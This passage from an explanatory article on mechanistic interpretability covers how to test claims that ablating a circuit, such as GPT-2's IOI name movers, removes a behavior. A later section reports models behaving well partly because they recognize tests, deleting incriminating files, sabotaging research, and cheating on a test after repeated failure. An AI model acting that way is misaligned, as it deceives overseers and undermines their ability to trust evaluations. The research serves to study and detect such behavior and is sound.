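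| Parts and method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The circuits in the first row look best on necessity and consistency, but they are hardly specific, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Someone who tested only addition would have found a large drop, a much smaller drop for the control, and a stable set of parts. They could easily have concluded that they had found the model's addition circuit, when they had mostly found parts that every task needs.

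These circuits consist largely of MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of parts for an average example included 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, depending on the task. There is little reason to expect a model to do much without those layers. The high share of MLP layers also weakens the necessity figure, because no control drawn from the remaining parts could contain as many of them as the circuit.

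The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

Li and Subramani also separated the parts unique to one task from those it shared with another. For addition, ablating the unique parts removed 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and 25% on the others. For the other five tasks, ablating the unique parts reduced accuracy elsewhere at least as much as on the task itself. The 17 parts that all six circuits shared in Llama 3.2 3B were 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words,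 regardless of the task.

Neuron-level circuits were much more specific. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by almost 30 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. But only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the shared circuit, so the circuit describes little of what happens on any one prompt. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which are learned patterns of activation intended to represent single concepts, had the same problem in the one model where the researchers tried them.

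These results are limited because the tasks all have short answers, the models are small, and some models were close to guessing on the logic questions, which left little accuracy to remove. A larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and separate. Even so, the results are a good reason to report any damage to several unrelated tasks when reporting that a behavior was removed.

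### Backups and unfamiliar inputs

If the behavior survives the ablation, the developer can look for backups, add them to the circuit and test the removal by ablating everything together. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run can show that they compensated, but it doesn't test the removal, because they won't be frozen in the released model. Each added backup makes the removed set larger, so the developer has to measure the damage to other tasks again.

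A simplified circuit description can mislead someone who wants to remove a behavior. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, a layer-2 attention head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets. Gao and colleagues found that a head in layer 3 does essentially the same thing, and that other parts of layer 3 amplify the layer-2 head's result. To simplify the description, they ablated the layer-3 contribution and scaled up the layer-2 one to compensate. They checked that the two signals were redundant, so this was reasonable for explaining the algorithm. But removing the behavior would require ablating both layers' contributions, and the simplified description includes only one.

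The same circuit shows how to test an account on new inputs. If the model averages over everything it has read, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. The team confirmed both predictions in the full model, with nothing ablated. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability. These results are better evidence that the circuit carries the behavior than another hundred sentences from the original template would be. To test a claim that removing the circuit removes the behavior, the developer would run the *ablated* model on such inputs.

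A model can rely on different features for different examples of the same familiar template. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found 256 sparse autoencoder features that mattered on at least half of their IOI examples. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. When they ablated each example's own most important features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

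The researchers could break the behavior on any given prompt, but they couldn't permanently remove it using the features common to many prompts. An evaluation that chooses a new set of parts for each prompt would greatly overstate how well a developer could remove the behavior by deleting one fixed set.

### Recovery after further training

A behavior can also return when someone trains the model again. Self-repair happens within a single run while the weights stay the same, whereas further training changes the weights and may rebuild the old mechanism or form a new one. A model can pass a test for one kind of recovery and fail a test for the other. Backups keep the behavior going after ablation, but even if a model has none and ablation stops the behavior, a little training could bring it back.

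Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied how the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small responds to harmful training and then to its reversal. They made three corrupted sets of IOI sentences. The first replaced the second "John" with a random name, and training on it caused no noticeable change in the circuit. The second ended each sentence with a random name that hadn't appeared before, and the third ended each with the repeated name, so that John gave the drink to John. After five passes through the third set, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. Most of the changes were in heads already in the circuit. The name movers began copying "John", and the negative name movers began suppressing "John" instead of "Mary".

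They then took the two models whose circuits had changed and trained them on correct sentences. Performance and the original mechanism both returned after a few passes. Name mover 9.9 went back to copying the right name, more strongly than before the corruption. The circuits they found in the retrained models accounted for 95% and 96% of the models' performance. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a date range with a later year.

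The return of the behavior is unsurprising, since the training sentences taught the task that the researchers tested. That the same heads resumed the same roles is more interesting, because it suggests that the harmful training had redirected the mechanism without erasing whatever made those heads suitable for it. A comparison with a model that had never learned the task would show whether the old mechanism made relearning faster.

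The experiment also didn't delete any heads. If a developer permanently set the three name movers to zero, training couldn't restore them, and the model would have to use other components instead. There is some evidence that it could. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the original, uncorrupted model on correct sentences, backup head 10.10 became an ordinary name mover after three passes, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The self-repair that followed ablation of head 9.9 also grew with training for a while before the pattern changed. They suspect that training had increased the number of backups, but they haven't confirmed this.

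Training can strengthen a behavior it doesn't target. Chhabra and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-2 that other people had trained further, one on instructions and one on mathematical papers. Their average logit differences on the IOI task were 5.39 and 4.5, respectively, compared with about 3.56 for the original. Nobody had removed the behavior from these models beforehand, so the increases don't show recovery after removal. But developers routinely train models on new data after testing them, and these figures are a reason to repeat the removal test after that training.

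A developer who makes a claim about recovery should report what training data they used and how much, because enough training can teach a model almost any simple task. An experiment of this kind can test whether the behavior returns after 1,000 steps of training on unrelated text, but it can't show that the behavior cannot return.

### Suppressing test awareness in large models

Anthropic has tried a related kind of removal on its commercial models. Its researchers found directions in the residual stream that represent a concept and subtracted them while the model ran, rather than ablating heads. Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to this method, since a direction can be much narrower than a whole head or MLP layer. The questions about controls, other inputs and remaining routes to the behavior still apply.

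Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) addresses the concern that the model might behave well in safety tests only because it recognized them as tests. The model was given 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The unmodified model said it might be in a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and took the unethical action in none of them. If its good behavior depended on recognizing tests, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse.

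Suppressing each of the test-awareness features made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8% or 9%, though most rates were between zero and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

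The effect depended heavily on the test. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, they stayed at zero. A version of the model from before the end of training was more sensitive. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on recognizing tests, and that training also improved its behavior in ways that don't depend on this.

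This supports the modest causal claim that changing these directions can make the model misbehave on some tests. The 8% or 9% is the highest result from several directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the suppression to produce visible effects without making the output incoherent, so it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that the suppression may have weakened the model's reasoning. In one case, the model carried out a series of routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should.

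A direction may also represent more than the concept it is named for. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction for test awareness may overlap with representations that directly affect safety behavior. Suppressing the direction could then change both test awareness and safety behavior, even if neither depends on the other. Anthropic considers such overlap unlikely for its directions, because the sentences used to build them don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

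To see whether the features matter when nobody suppresses them, Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features' activity predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This fits the suppression results, but it leaves most of the variation in the model's behavior unexplained.

The zero on the financial-crime test is even harder to interpret. The model's good behavior there may have nothing to do with recognizing tests, or the model may still have recognized the test through a representation that the researchers hadn't suppressed. Counting how often it mentions testing can't settle this, because a model can represent something without writing about it.

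*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It studies a model that produces a particular marker in its output when it appears to be under evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset, while subtracting or adding directions had less effect. The behavior clearly depended on how the model interpreted its situation, but suppressing a direction revealed only part of that dependence, much as an ablation does when it leaves a second route open.

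The same caution applies to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which outside researchers suppressed a test-awareness direction in two models. If the models had been hiding a preference for their own survival during tests, their self-preservation scores should have risen. Neither model's score rose, which is some evidence against concealment in those two models. The researchers couldn't run the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that mentioned testing most often (42.6% of cases).

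Anthropic repeated its approach with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that model's system card, suppressing representations of testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. "Suppressing test awareness makes the model misaligned" would therefore be too broad a claim, even for this one model.

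Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes representations of desperation that became more active as the model repeatedly failed a task, then less active when it cheated on the test. This timing makes them a good candidate cause of the cheating, and the system card adds that strengthening or weakening representations of emotions can shift a model's behavior. To show that removing the desperation representations would remove the cheating, researchers would have to suppress them during those tasks and count how often the model still cheated.

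### A verdict on the name movers

The final claim should include the test conditions. "Removing circuit C removes the behavior" might become "With C mean-ablated, the model did the task at chance on these 2,000 prompts, lost less than 2 points on five other tasks, and did not recover after 1,000 steps of training on general text." If a developer skipped one of these tests, the claim should leave out the part that depends on it.

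The table applies the steps to the claim "GPT-2 small's IOI behavior depends only on the three name movers", using results from several groups. The groups used different ablation methods, so the logit differences in separate rows aren't directly comparable.

| Step | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the terms | Sentences from the 15 original templates; average logit difference; removal means no remaining preference for the right name | The claim can now fail |
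| Ablate the three heads | The logit difference falls by 5% in the original experiment and 11% in the replication | Fails |
| Compare with a control | A control could show that a large drop was not specific to these heads, but the drop is small | Cannot rescue the claim |
| Check other tasks | In GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the IOI circuit's heads also serve a task about colored objects, according to earlier work cited by Li and Subramani | Specificity doubtful |
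| Look for backups | Freezing the eight documented backups raises the loss from 0.28 to 0.85, out of 2.57 | Other heads compensate, and two-thirds of the preference remains even with the backups frozen |
| Try other inputs | An extra sentence about Mary changes what the S-inhibition heads attend to | No support beyond the templates |
| Train further | Backup head 10.10 becomes a name mover in Chhabra and colleagues' experiment, with no heads ablated | Another head can learn the role |
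| Word the claim | "On these templates, the three name movers contribute most directly to the right name in the intact model, but ablating them leaves at least 89% of the model's preference" | Original claim false; this one supported |
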